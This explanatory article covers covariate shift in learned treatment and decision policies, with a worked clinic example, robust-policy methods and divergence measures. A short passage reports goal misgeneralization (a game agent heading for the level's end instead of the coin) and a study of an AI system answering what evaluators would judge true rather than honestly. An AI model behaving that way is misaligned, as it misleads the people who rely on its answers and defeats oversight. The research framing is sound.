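# Covariate shift in learned decision policies: why good performance on source contexts need not carry over to target contexts

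## What is covariate shift when the thing learned is a policy?

Covariate shift occurs when people learn something from one set of situations and use it in a different set, but any given situation still leads to the same outcomes. Statisticians first studied it in prediction, where a risk score that fits middle-aged patients may fit the very old badly. The problem grows when the thing learned is a decision policy, a rule for choosing what to do, such as whom to give a drug, which advertisement to show a visitor or how to move a robot arm. A policy can perform well where its developers trained it and poorly elsewhere, even though each action has the same effects in any given situation.

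In the standard set-up, called a contextual bandit, a decision-maker sees a context x, takes an action a and receives a reward r, a number that measures how well the action turned out. The context is everything the decision-maker sees before acting. Statisticians call this information covariates, and machine-learning researchers call it inputs. A policy π assigns each context an action, or a probability π(a|x) for each possible action. Learners usually search only a limited set of policies, called a policy class, such as all the rules that a logistic regression or a neural network of a certain size can represent.

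Contexts in the learning data follow a source distribution P, and contexts at the place of use follow a target distribution Q. The value of a policy is its average reward under one of these distributions, so every policy has a source value and a target value. If m(x, a) stands for the average reward of action a in context x, the target value is

V(π, Q) = Σ Q(x) π(a|x) m(x, a),

where the sum runs over all contexts and actions. With P in place of Q, the same formula gives the source value.

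The oracle policy takes the best action in every context. For a choice between treating and not treating, *Optimal Policy Adaptation Under Covariate Shift* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) defines it as treating whenever the expected effect of treatment in that context is zero or more. The oracle policy may lie outside the policy class, in which case the best a learner can do is the best-in-class policy, the one with the highest value in the class under a stated distribution. Regret is how far a policy's value falls below the oracle policy's value under the same distribution, though usage varies. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for External Validity under a Covariate Shift* (Kato, Uehara and Yasui, 2020) compares with the best-in-class policy instead, which can give a smaller number when the class leaves out the oracle policy.

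### A clinic with younger and older patients

Suppose a clinic has to decide who receives a treatment. The context is the patient's age group, younger or older. The reward is the change in outcome relative to no treatment, which is +2 for a treated younger patient, −1 for a treated older patient, and 0 for an untreated patient. Younger patients make up 90% of the source population and 20% of the target population.

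| Policy | Source value | Target value | Source regret | Target regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−1) = 1.7 | 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Treat the younger only | 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 | 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 | 1.8 | 0.4 |

"Treat the younger only" is the oracle policy, so its regret is zero in both the source and the target. Its value still drops from 1.8 to 0.4 because the target has fewer patients whom the treatment helps. A fall in value therefore does not show that a policy makes mistakes. "Treat everyone" mistakenly treats older patients in both places. Its regret is 0.1 in the source, which a modest trial could easily miss, and 0.8 in the target, where the clinic would do better to treat nobody.

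Counting untreated patients as 0 simplifies the example. In a real clinic, the older patients' outcomes without treatment would probably differ too, but that would change every policy's target value by the same amount, so the regret in the table would stay the same.

### The formal condition and where the name comes from

Covariate shift occurs when P(x) differs from Q(x) but p(r|x, a), the distribution of reward given context and action, is the same in source and target. The density ratio w(x) = Q(x)/P(x) is how many times as common a context is in the target as in the source. For the clinic, it is 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22, for younger patients and 0.8/0.1 = 8 for older ones. The support of a distribution is the set of contexts it can produce. Here P and Q have the same support because both age groups appear in both places.

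The term goes back to regression. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, had in mind sample surveys and designed experiments, where the covariates in the sample follow a different distribution from those in the whole population. Suppose the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces the true relation. Shimodaira proved that, in large samples, the best weight for each observation is then the covariates' density in the population divided by their density in the sample, whereas equal weights are best if the model is correct.

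Concept shift is a change in p(r|x, a), as when a new standard of care alters what a drug achieves in the same kind of patient. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* defines label shift as a change in how often each outcome occurs while the distribution of inputs given the outcome stays fixed. This is a natural assumption in diagnosis because diseases cause symptoms. The terms are not fully standard: *Subgroup Identification and Individualized Treatment Policies* (2026) calls a change in conditional outcomes "mechanism shift", and *Survival analysis under label shift* (2025) reserves "concept shift" for cases where the covariates keep their distribution. The wider definition of concept shift, which lets the covariate distribution change too, is more useful for policies because contexts and effects can change together.

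Whether a change counts as covariate shift also depends on what the context contains. If the clinic does not record age, all patients look alike. The average effect of treatment is +1.7 in the source and −0.4 in the target, so the same change is now concept shift. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, discuss a similar case in which researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and want to apply the results in New York, where people are older on average. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, they can average the age-specific effects using New York's ages as weights. But if they instead measured language proficiency, which is correlated with age but does not influence the response, a New Yorker and an Angeleno of equal proficiency may differ in age and so respond differently to the treatment. *Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome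 Distribution Shift* (2026) states the general rule that the assumption of equal conditional outcomes fails whenever unmeasured characteristics that alter the treatment's effect are distributed differently in the two populations.

### What a policy adds to the prediction problem

A photograph labeled "cat" is enough to score any classifier on that photograph, but a treated patient's record contains only the outcome under treatment, so it cannot directly score a policy that would have left the patient untreated. All policy data have this limitation, because a decision-maker receives a reward only for the action taken.

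The actions in the source data matter as well as the contexts. They came from a logging policy β(a|x), perhaps the habits of the clinic's doctors. Each pair of context and action therefore has probability P(x)β(a|x) in the source records, but probability Q(x)π(a|x) under a new policy π in the target. *Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation under General Covariate Shift in Contextual Bandits* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) treats the pair as the covariate and splits the change in its distribution into context shift (from P to Q) and action shift (from β to π). The paper calls action shift "policy shift" and the two together "general covariate shift". Much of the older work on estimating a policy's value from another policy's records deals only with action shift and assumes P = Q.

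The two parts multiply:

Q(x)π(a|x) / P(x)β(a|x) = w(x) × π(a|x)/β(a|x).

Suppose the doctors at the source clinic treated half of the younger patients and one in ten of the older. Of 1,000 source records, 100 are for older patients, only 10 of whom were treated. Under the policy "treat everyone", 800 of 1,000 target patients would be older and treated. Older treated patients would therefore be 80 times as common in the target as in the source, with a factor of 8 from the change in patients and a factor of 10 from the change in treatment habits. Under "treat the younger only", the 800 older target patients would be untreated, compared with 90 in the source, a ratio of just under 9. The size of the action shift therefore depends on the policy being evaluated, while the context shift is the same for every policy.

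An experimenter who randomised the treatment knows β exactly but, as Kato and colleagues point out, still has to estimate w(x) from samples of source and target contexts.

Definitions vary in this literature. Guo and colleagues define their density ratio as source over target, the inverse of w. Some authors also use "covariate shift" for a difference between people who received different actions within a single data set. At the source clinic, about 98% of treated patients are younger, compared with 83% of untreated patients. That difference would be covariate shift in this second sense even if the target were identical to the source.

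All this assumes that the policy's actions don't affect which contexts it faces. That is false when decisions come in sequence and each action helps determine the next context.

### When source data determine target value

Often the source data contain contexts, actions and rewards, while the target data contain only contexts. *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* (Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of drug regulation, where only a small number of trial participants have taken a drug before its approval, but researchers can collect the baseline characteristics of many eligible patients from routine records. Source data and target contexts identify a policy's target value if, given unlimited amounts of both, only one value is compatible with them. Identification requires assumptions that the data do not guarantee.

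The source must have no hidden common causes of action and reward. Suppose half of the older patients are frail and fare 4 points worse than the robust half, whether or not they are treated. Suppose also that doctors notice frailty but do not record it, and treat only the robust patients. Relative to untreated robust patients, treated older patients then average −1 and untreated ones −4. The treatment appears to add 3 points for older patients when it actually takes 1 away. Randomising the treatment removes this bias.

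To let us compute the target value of every policy, the source must also contain every action in every context. For a particular policy, it only needs to contain the actions that policy would take in each context. If no doctor had ever treated an older patient, for example, we could still compute the target value of "treat the younger only", but not that of "treat everyone".

Covariate shift requires the distribution of reward given context and action to be the same in source and target. Identifying a policy's value requires only that the averages of these distributions match. Dahabreh and colleagues show that an even weaker condition, equal treatment effects at each x, identifies the difference in average outcome between two treatments, though not the average outcome under either. That difference is enough to choose between policies in the clinic. They call the assumption of equal averages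 "strong and untestable", and analysts have to justify it from subject knowledge, at least until they have some outcomes from the target. They also assume that taking part in a trial does not itself affect outcomes, as it might if patients behave differently under observation.

Finally, the source must contain data wherever the target has contexts. Under these assumptions, an analyst can estimate V(π, Q) by replacing m(x, a) in its formula with the average source reward for each context and action, and weighting by how often each context occurs in the target. For "treat everyone", this again gives 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × (−1), where both effects come from the source and only the age shares come from the target.

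Papers state this last condition in different directions. Dahabreh and colleagues require every target context to have a positive probability of source membership. *Study designs for extending causal inferences from a randomized trial* (2019) states the condition in the same direction, as do Cheng and Chen (2026) in *Causal Generalization of Continuous Treatment Effects under Covariate Shift*, who also require that every treatment level be possible in every target context. Kato and colleagues impose a stronger condition, a fixed upper limit on Q(x)/P(x). Liu and colleagues, however, state the condition for source contexts, and explain it as meaning that everyone in the source has a positive probability of belonging to the target.

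The condition should instead require every target context to occur in the source, as two variants of the clinic show. If the source contains only younger patients and the target is still 80% older, every source context occurs in the target, so the condition holds as Liu and colleagues word it. But the target value of "treat everyone" is 0.4 + 0.8 × (effect on older patients), and the source data are equally compatible with an effect of −1, which gives −0.4, and an effect of +2, which gives 2.0. If the source has both groups and the target only younger patients, the condition as worded fails, but the target value is still known to be 2 because the older source patients have no bearing on it. The mistake is probably only in the wording, since one of Liu and colleagues' estimators fits the usual condition. It weights each source record by (1 − s)/s, where s is the probability that a person with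 that context belongs to the source. The weight is zero for contexts found only in the source (s = 1), which does no harm, and undefined for contexts found only in the target (s = 0).

The condition can be violated in practice. Dive into Deep Learning describes a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. The startup took its healthy samples from university students because healthy older men were hard to recruit. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly, but by age, diet and hormone levels as much as by disease. According to the book, conventional methods were unlikely to correct the problem.

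Even when every condition holds, identification means only that the target value could be recovered from unlimited source data. With 1,000 records from the source clinic, an analyst estimating the target value of "treat everyone" would have only ten treated older patients to represent 80% of the target population.

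## Why does a policy do worse when the right action in each context is unchanged?

Covariate shift does not change the best action in any context. Liu and colleagues prove that the oracle policy depends only on the sign of the treatment effect in each context. Source and target therefore share an oracle policy, and a learner that found it in the source could use it in the target with zero regret.

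Mo, Qi and Liu (2020), in *Learning Optimal Distributionally Robust Individualized Treatment Rules*, give a short argument for this invariance. Let C(x) be the effect of treatment in context x, and let d(x) be +1 if a rule treats and −1 if it does not. They score a rule by the average of C(x)d(x), which compares it with the rule that does the opposite for everyone. Each term is largest when d(x) has the same sign as C(x), and changing how often each context occurs cannot alter that sign. The best rule is also unchanged by any concept shift that preserves the sign of C(x) in every context. If a new standard of care halved the treatment's effect in both age groups, the clinic should still treat only the younger patients. Adjaho and Christensen (2022), in *Externally Valid Policy Choice*, prove a related result that the best policy in a restricted class is robust to certain shifts in outcomes,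 provided that the distribution of patients' characteristics stays the same.

If every target context also occurs in the source, a policy with no source regret takes a best action in all of them, so it has no target regret. A policy with target regret must therefore either have had some regret in the source, perhaps too little to notice, or face contexts that never occurred there.

### Rare mistakes become common

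Regret adds up the loss in each context, weighted by how often the context occurs:

regret(π, Q) = Σ Q(x) ℓ(x),

where ℓ(x) is the gap between the average reward of the best action at x and that of the policy. "Treat everyone" loses 1 on each older patient and nothing on younger ones. Older patients are eight times as common in the target, so its regret rises from 0.1 to 0.8.

A learner may well settle for such a policy, because training usually stops at an approximate optimum. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) study a simulated mouse that earns a reward for reaching cheese in a maze. In most training mazes the cheese is in the top-left corner, so going to the corner works nearly as well as going to the cheese. Let α be the share of training mazes where the two goals conflict, and β the share in deployment. Total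 rewards are scaled between 0 and 1, and C is a lower bound on the reward lost by pursuing the corner in a maze where the goals conflict. They prove that if training accepts any policy within ε of the best average reward, and α is no larger than ε, then at least one acceptable policy pursues the corner in deployment and falls more than βC short of the best. This shows that training can return such a policy, but not how likely it is to do so. Similarly, at the clinic, a learner who accepts anything within 0.1 of the best source value may end up with "treat everyone".

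### A restricted policy class has to compromise

Now suppose the clinic records age but must treat all patients alike. Of the two rules left, "treat everyone" is better in the source and "treat nobody" is better in the target. If p is the share of younger patients, treating everyone earns 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1, so treating nobody is better when p is below one third.

More source data would only make the clinic more confident in the wrong rule. Of the target regret of 0.8, 0.4 comes from the restriction on which rules the clinic can use, since even "treat nobody" has a regret of 0.4. The other 0.4 comes from choosing the rule on the source population instead of the target population.

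Such restrictions are common. *Leave No One Undermined* (2025) mentions anti-discrimination laws and a preference for simple rules, such as eligibility based on a single score. *More Efficient Policy Learning via Optimal Retargeting* (Kallus, 2019) notes that an analyst may need patients' ethnicity to correct for confounding but still want a policy that ignores it.

Mo and colleagues simulated a larger example with two covariates. A cubic curve separates the patients who benefit from those who do not, but the policy class contains only straight-line boundaries. They fitted the best line for the source on 10,000 simulated patients, so sampling error had little effect. When they shifted the means of both covariates, that line scored 0.29 in the target, against 5.31 for the best line there, a shortfall of 94%. A straight line can follow only part of the curve, and the best part to follow depends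 on the distribution of the patients' covariates.

Prediction has the same problem, which is why Shimodaira's weights are useful for misspecified models. An over-constrained model may fit well only in some regions, as *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) explains. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) therefore uses the target's covariate distribution to define the best coefficients for a misspecified linear model.

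Even a clinic that is free to choose any policy can choose a bad one if it relies on a poor prediction model. Suppose it must pick one of two models of the treatment effect. Model A is 0.4 too high for everyone, predicting 2.4 for younger patients and −0.6 for older ones. Model B is correct for younger patients but predicts +0.25 for older ones, which is 1.25 too high. In the source, the mean squared error is 0.16 for A and 0.1 × 1.25² ≈ 0.156 for B, so least squares selects B. A clinic that follows B treats everyone, whereas following A would have given the right action for both groups. In the target, B's mean squared error is 1.25, nearly eight times A's.

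*Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy, 2024) uses a construction of this kind to prove that, even with unlimited data, covariate shift can multiply the squared error from misspecification by the largest density ratio. The selected model's errors are concentrated where the source has few observations, and are offset by a better fit elsewhere.

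### Rare contexts supply too little data

Even if a clinic can decide separately for each age group whether to treat, and makes no modelling error, it still has to estimate the treatment's effects. Suppose it runs a trial on 1,000 source patients, 900 younger and 100 older, and treats half of each group. If outcomes within each group have a standard deviation of 5, the estimated effect has a standard error of √(25/50 + 25/50) = 1.0 for the older patients and √(25/450 + 25/450) ≈ 0.33 for the younger patients.

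The true effect on younger patients, +2, is six standard errors from zero, so its estimate will almost never have the wrong sign. The effect on older patients, −1, is only one standard error from zero, so its estimate will be positive about 16% of the time. When that happens, the clinic adopts "treat everyone", which has a regret of 0.1 in the source and 0.8 in the target. Averaged over many trials, including those where the sign is right, regret is about 0.016 in the source and 0.13 in the target.

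A trial of the same size in the target would include 800 older patients and have only about a 0.2% chance of giving the wrong sign for that group. The 1,000 source patients include only as many older people as 125 target patients would, an eightfold loss that matches the factor in Amortila and colleagues' general bound. Unlike the harm from a restricted class, this harm shrinks with more source data. With 4,000 source patients, the chance of a wrong sign for the older group falls to about 2%.

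Ordinary records can be less informative than a trial. If doctors had treated only one in ten of the older patients, the standard error would be √(25/10 + 25/90), or about 1.7, and the estimated effect would have the wrong sign 27% of the time even without confounding. With many covariates, some patients may have no close match who received the other action. Kallus points out that parametric models then extrapolate from better-covered contexts. Flexible models have little nearby data to use.

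### Source data can leave the right action undetermined

A learner whose source data include no older patients will still produce an action for them, but that action will depend on the form of the model and the training procedure. For example, a regression that assumes treatment has the same effect for everyone would recommend treating them.

Such gaps are hard to notice when each feature value appears in the source data and only the combination is new. Suppose every younger source patient walks in and every older one has a doctor's referral. "Treat the younger" and "treat the walk-ins" then select the same source patients, and both have zero source regret. If half of each age group walks in at the target clinic, "treat the walk-ins" treats younger patients who make up 10% of the population, for a gain of 2 each, and older patients who make up 40%, for a loss of 1 each. Its value is −0.2,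 and its regret is 0.6. More source records would not have distinguished the two rules, because the source population has no older walk-ins or referred younger patients.

*Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift* (2023) describes the same ambiguity in a model that adds a function of one input to a function of another. When the source data cannot be used to tell the two inputs' effects apart, a model that relies only on either input can be optimal on that data. If the inputs vary independently, the data determine both functions up to a constant.

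*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a video game agent that was rewarded only for collecting a coin. The agent learned to go to the end of the level instead, which coincided with collecting the coin during training but not afterwards. Robot policies can similarly follow the wrong cue.

Even correct feedback may not determine which policy a system learns. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, consider an AI system that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. Its developers cannot observe whether the sun was shining, so they cannot directly check its answers about sunshine. A system that gives its honest best guess and one that gives whatever the evaluators would judge true can earn the same reward throughout training. The paper proves that no training strategy based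 only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee the honest system, even if all the feedback is correct.

### Should a learner choose an easy population or prepare for a bad one?

Kallus and Mo et al. draw opposite lessons from the fact that the oracle policy does not change between populations. Kallus reasons that if the best policy is the same in every population, a learner may as well train on the one that is easiest to learn from, which he calls retargeting. This requires that the policy class contain an oracle policy and that every context keep some positive weight. His weights favour contexts where outcomes are less noisy and past decision-makers used all the actions. With two actions and equal noise, a context's weight is proportional to the share of patients treated times the share untreated. Suppose older patients are 10% of the source population, and doctors treated a tenth of them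 and half of the younger patients. The weights for younger and older patients are then in the ratio 0.25 to 0.09, and the older patients' share of the training population falls to about 4%.

Mo and colleagues instead choose the rule with the best worst-case score over all populations within a set distance of the source. In *Rejoinder* (2020), a reply to commentaries on both papers, Kallus calls his own approach optimistic and theirs pessimistic.

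If the clinic knows the effects and can set a rule for each age group, the two approaches give the same rule, because treating only the younger patients is best for every mix of patients. They can give different rules when the policy class is restricted. If the clinic must treat everyone alike, retargeting gives even less weight to the patients who make up most of the target population, which strengthens the case for the wrong rule.

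Kallus accepts that retargeting can change the best policy in a restricted class. He defends it on practical grounds, arguing that the eventual population is usually unknown, so there is no special reason to optimise for the source population either, and that retargeting is "generally a safe bet". In his simulations with poor coverage of some actions, retargeting cut regret about tenfold when the class contained the oracle policy. When the class did not contain it, retargeting still helped in moderate samples, but one of the standard methods did slightly better in the largest samples.

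Retargeting can increase regret even when the policy class contains the oracle policy. Li, Li and Luedtke (2020), in *Discussion of Kallus (2020) and Mo, Qi, and Liu (2020)*, simulated 2,000 patients and looked for the covariate value above which treatment helps. In one design, outcomes were least noisy among patients for whom treatment made no difference. Retargeting concentrated on those patients, whose outcomes gave no information about the threshold, and its average regret was 0.052, against 0.004 with equal weights. In another design, the data were good near the threshold, and retargeting had the lower regret, 0.006 against 0.053. Kallus replied that the unfavourable cases were designed to be unfavourable, and that there is no general reason to expect the original population to be better. That may be true before anyone has seen the data, but a clinic often has some idea of where a treatment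 starts to help, and can check whether the weights neglect patients near that point.

The worst-case approach also has a drawback, since it can reduce performance in the source. In Mo and colleagues' example with straight-line boundaries, the robust rule fell only 9% short of the best line in the target, but 37% short in the source. Mandal (2026), in *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data*, reports a more favourable trade-off in simulations based on a Californian welfare-to-work programme. Worst-case learning did better than the standard method when the training and test counties differed, and remained competitive when they did not.

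The rule a cautious learner chooses can depend on how it measures the worst case. Suppose the clinic must treat everyone alike and older patients could make up anything from 10% to 80% of the target. Measured by value relative to no treatment, "treat everyone" could fall to −0.4 while "treat nobody" stays at 0, so the learner chooses to treat nobody. Mo and colleagues' score compares each rule with its opposite. Its worst cases are −0.4 for "treat everyone" and −1.7 for "treat nobody", so the learner chooses to treat everyone. Minimising the worst regret, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose for the maze, leads to the same choice, because the worst regret is 0.8 for "treat everyone" and 1.8 for "treat nobody". Treating everyone is the wrong choice if 80% of the target patients turn out to be older.

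Retargeting is the better choice when the policy class contains the oracle policy, or nearly does, and the main difficulty is that past decision-makers rarely tried some actions. Guarding against the worst population makes more sense when the class must stay restricted and the target is uncertain but probably close to the source. Mo and colleagues recommend their method only for fairly close populations. Li and colleagues point out that for distant ones, the set of possible populations has to be so large that it includes many that are very different from the target. A clinic that knows 80% of its target patients will be older needs neither approach, because it can weight its source records to match and see that treating everyone would do harm.

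Neither method provides evidence about contexts missing from the source. Retargeting only reweights existing records, and Mo and colleagues' worst case covers only populations whose contexts can all occur in the source.

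## How is the distance between source and target contexts measured?

Mo and colleagues' worst-case method protects a clinic against every population within a set distance of the source. People need to measure that distance to use the method, or to judge whether another clinic's patients are similar enough to borrow that clinic's policy. Statisticians call the resulting number a divergence. It is normally zero when the two distributions are identical, but unlike an ordinary distance, it can change when the source and target are swapped.

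Some divergences are based on the density ratio w(x), some on the averages of chosen functions of the context, and some on disagreements between policies the learner could choose. An analyst can estimate nearly all of them from contexts alone, before the target clinic has treated anyone.

### Measures built from the density ratio

The simplest measure is the largest density ratio. For the clinic it is 8, the ratio for older patients, so no policy's regret can be more than 8 times as large on the target as on the source. The regret of "treat everyone" grows by exactly this factor. The drawback is that a single context determines the largest ratio, even if that context is rare. Suppose one source patient in a million and one target patient in ten thousand have some combination of illnesses. The largest ratio is then at least 100, even though the change affects very few patients.

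The Kullback–Leibler divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio over target contexts:

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) ln w(x).

For the clinic this is 0.2 × ln 0.22 + 0.8 × ln 8, or about 1.36 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). It indicates how easily one could tell that a group of patients came from the target by looking at their contexts. Since e^1.36 is about 3.9, a target patient's age group is, on geometric average, 3.9 times as likely under Q as under P.

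The chi-squared divergence is the variance of the density ratio among source contexts:

χ²(Q‖P) = Σ P(x)(w(x) − 1)².

The clinic's value is 0.9 × (0.22 − 1)² + 0.1 × (8 − 1)² ≈ 5.44. Older patients make up only a tenth of the source but contribute 4.9 of this, because squaring gives large ratios a lot of weight.

The Rényi divergences connect these measures through a parameter α, called the order:

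D_α(Q‖P) = ln(Σ Q(x)^α P(x)^(1−α)) / (α − 1).

As α approaches 1, the Rényi divergence becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence. At α = 2 it equals ln(1 + χ²), which is 1.86 for the clinic, and as α goes to infinity it approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio, 2.08. A higher order therefore gives more weight to contexts that are much more common in the target than in the source.

All these measures are asymmetric. If the clinic with mostly older patients were the source instead, the largest ratio would be 4.5, the Kullback–Leibler divergence 1.15 and the chi-squared divergence 3.06. The direction matters most when one population lacks some contexts. If the source has no older patients, w(x) is infinite for them, and so is every measure above. The reversed divergence, KL(P‖Q), is only ln(1/0.2) ≈ 1.61, so an analyst who computes the divergence in the wrong direction could miss that the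 source has no data on older patients, who make up 80% of the target.

An infinite value correctly means that the source has no data on some target patients. But if everyone in the target is over 65, the distance is infinite whether the oldest patient in the source is 64 or the source is made up of children.

### Measures that compare averages

Another approach is to choose a set F of test functions, average each one over source and target contexts, and report the largest gap:

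sup |E_P f(x) − E_Q f(x)|, over all f in F.

E_P and E_Q are averages under the two distributions, and "sup" is the largest value or, if there is no largest, the limit that increasing values approach. Divergences of this form are called integral probability metrics, and they are symmetric.

If F contains every function with values between 0 and 1, the result is the total variation distance. It equals the largest difference between the source and target probabilities of any one set of contexts. For the clinic, the set with the largest difference is the older patients, so the distance is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. Some authors double this distance. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) uses the doubled version, called the L1 or variation divergence, which would be 1.4 for the clinic.

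Total variation gives little weight to rare contexts. Suppose 0.1% of source patients and 2% of target patients have an allergy, and giving the drug to one of them lowers the outcome score by 50 points. A policy that doesn't account for the allergy has an average regret of 0.05 in the source and 1.0 in the target, but the total variation distance is only 0.019 and the Kullback–Leibler divergence is about 0.04. The largest ratio of target to source probability is 20, which does reveal the change.

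Total variation equals half the source average of |w(x) − 1|, so it is also a ratio-based measure. Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues (2009) proved in *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification* that it is the only non-trivial measure that is both an integral probability metric and a φ-divergence. The φ-divergences, which include the Kullback–Leibler and chi-squared divergences, are averages of some function of the density ratio.

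The Wasserstein distance takes account of how different the contexts are. It is the smallest average distance the source contexts must be moved to match the target distribution. Suppose younger patients are all 40 and older ones all 75, and older patients make up 10% of the source and 80% of the target. Matching the target then means moving 70% of the patients by 35 years, so the distance is 0.7 × 35 = 24.5 years. If the source had no older patients, the distance would be 0.8 × 35 = 28 years, which is larger but still finite.

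This advantage depends on a meaningful distance between contexts. Measuring age in decades turns 24.5 into 2.45, which is harmless, but most contexts mix quantities such as age, blood pressure and postcode that have no common scale. Somebody has to decide how many years of age equal ten points of blood pressure, and that choice can change which of two targets looks closer to the source.

The Wasserstein distance limits how much a policy's value can change only if rewards also vary smoothly with the context. This is because its test functions change by at most one unit per unit of distance. The effect of treatment falls by 3 over 35 years, or about 0.086 a year. Over a distance of 24.5 years, that gives a drop of 2.1, which matches the fall in the value of "treat everyone" from 1.7 to −0.4. If the effect instead jumped from +2 to −1 on a patient's 65th birthday, a source of patients just under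 65 and a target of patients just over 65 would be only weeks apart in Wasserstein distance, but the value of "treat everyone" would drop by 3.

*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) therefore requires both the loss and the predictor to change no faster than a fixed rate. It uses optimal transport, the theory behind the Wasserstein distance, because the usual definitions of concept shift compare outcomes at the same context, which is impossible if that context occurs in only one population. The method pairs source contexts with nearby target contexts and compares the outcomes within each pair. It makes the pairing unique by adding a penalty on how far it departs from random pairing, but with this penalty even two identical populations generally have a distance above zero.

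The pairing can also count covariate shift as concept shift. In the clinic, it would match most older target patients with younger source patients. The two groups' treatment effects differ by 3, so with a negligible penalty the method would give a concept shift of about 2.1, even though the effect at each age has stayed the same. This is acceptable in a bound on total error, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to know what had changed.

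Maximum mean discrepancy uses test functions defined by a kernel, a function k(x, x′) that scores the similarity of two contexts. The squared discrepancy is the average similarity of two source contexts, plus that of two target contexts, minus twice the average similarity of a source and a target context. For the clinic, a Gaussian kernel with a width of 10 years gives the age groups almost no similarity and the discrepancy is 0.99, while a width of 100 years makes them nearly alike and lowers it to 0.24. A poor kernel can hide a shift completely. For example, a kernel that multiplies two ages compares only the means, so the discrepancy is zero between a source of 50-year-olds and a target split evenly between 20- and 80-year-olds.

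### Measures tied to the policy class

Total variation searches over every possible set of contexts, including sets that no available policy could treat differently from the rest. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, point out that it can therefore be large even when adaptation is easy. The HΔH-divergence of Ben-David and colleagues considers only differences that matter to a particular class H of yes-or-no rules, which here are policies that treat or do not treat:

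d_HΔH(P, Q) = 2 sup |Pr_P[h(x) ≠ h′(x)] − Pr_Q[h(x) ≠ h′(x)]|, over all pairs h, h′ in H.

The definition compares pairs of policies because a policy's mistakes are its disagreements with the right policy. The right policy isn't known in advance, so the definition treats every policy in the class as a candidate. If the right policy is in the class, and no pair disagrees much more often in one population than in the other, then no policy's error rate can differ much between the two populations.

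For the clinic, the divergence depends on which rules H contains. If H contains only "treat everyone" and "treat nobody", the two rules disagree about every patient in both populations, so the divergence is 2 × |1 − 1| = 0. Adding "treat the younger only" raises the divergence to 2 × |0.1 − 0.8| = 1.4, because this rule and "treat everyone" disagree about 10% of source patients and 80% of target patients. Adding "treat the older only" as well leaves it at 1.4.

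The divergence is zero in the two-rule clinic of the previous section, even though the better rule in the source is the worse one in the target. It is zero because neither rule distinguishes between patients, and neither is right for all of them. Error bounds cover this case with a separate term for how well any single rule can do in both populations.

The discrepancy distance of Mansour and colleagues extends the idea beyond yes-or-no rules. It replaces the probability of disagreement with the average of any loss function L:

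disc_L(P, Q) = max |E_P L(h(x), h′(x)) − E_Q L(h(x), h′(x))|, over all pairs h, h′ in H.

When L counts disagreements, the discrepancy is half the HΔH-divergence, so it is 0.7 for the clinic with four rules. When L is squared error, the discrepancy also applies to models of the treatment effect, such as models A and B from the previous section. Their predictions differ by 0.4 for younger patients and 0.85 for older ones. The average squared difference is about 0.22 in the source and 0.61 in the target, so the discrepancy for a class containing only these two models is 0.39.

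The discrepancy is symmetric, but it can be zero for distributions that differ, even with an ordinary class such as bounded linear functions. For example, with squared error and linear functions of a single covariate, it depends only on the average of the squared covariate, so two distributions with the same average have zero discrepancy even if they differ in other ways.

| Measure | Clinic | Source and target swapped | No older patients in source |
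|---|---|---|---|
| Largest density ratio | 8 | 4.5 | infinite |
| Kullback–Leibler | 1.36 | 1.15 | infinite |
| Chi-squared | 5.44 | 3.06 | infinite |
| Rényi, order 2 | 1.86 | 1.40 | infinite |
| Total variation | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Wasserstein (ages 40 and 75) | 24.5 years | 24.5 years | 28 years |
| Maximum mean discrepancy (width 10 years) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.13 |
| HΔH, "treat everyone" and "treat nobody" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
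| HΔH, all four rules | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.6 |

### Estimating a divergence from samples

With two age groups, an analyst can count patients, but some measures are still easier to estimate than others. In a sample of 100 source patients, the share of older people could plausibly come out between 4% and 16%. If the target share is known to be 80%, the estimated largest ratio would range from 20 to 5, but the estimated total variation distance only from 0.76 to 0.64. Sriperumbudur and colleagues found more generally that their estimators of integral probability metrics, including the Wasserstein distance and maximum mean discrepancy, converge faster than estimators of φ-divergences.

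When contexts contain many continuous measurements, two samples will rarely share an exact context. When they share none, the total variation distance between them is 1, even if they come from the same population. Ben-David and colleagues note that without assumptions about the distributions, no finite sample gives accurate estimates of either the total variation distance or the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

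Restricting attention to a policy class solves this statistical problem, as long as the class has a finite VC dimension. This is the largest number of contexts for which the class contains a rule for every possible way of dividing them into treated and untreated. Suppose an analyst has m contexts from each population, and let d̂ be the divergence between the two samples. For a class of VC dimension d, Ben-David and colleagues show that with probability at least 1 − δ,

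d_H(P, Q) ≤ d̂_H + 4√((d ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m).

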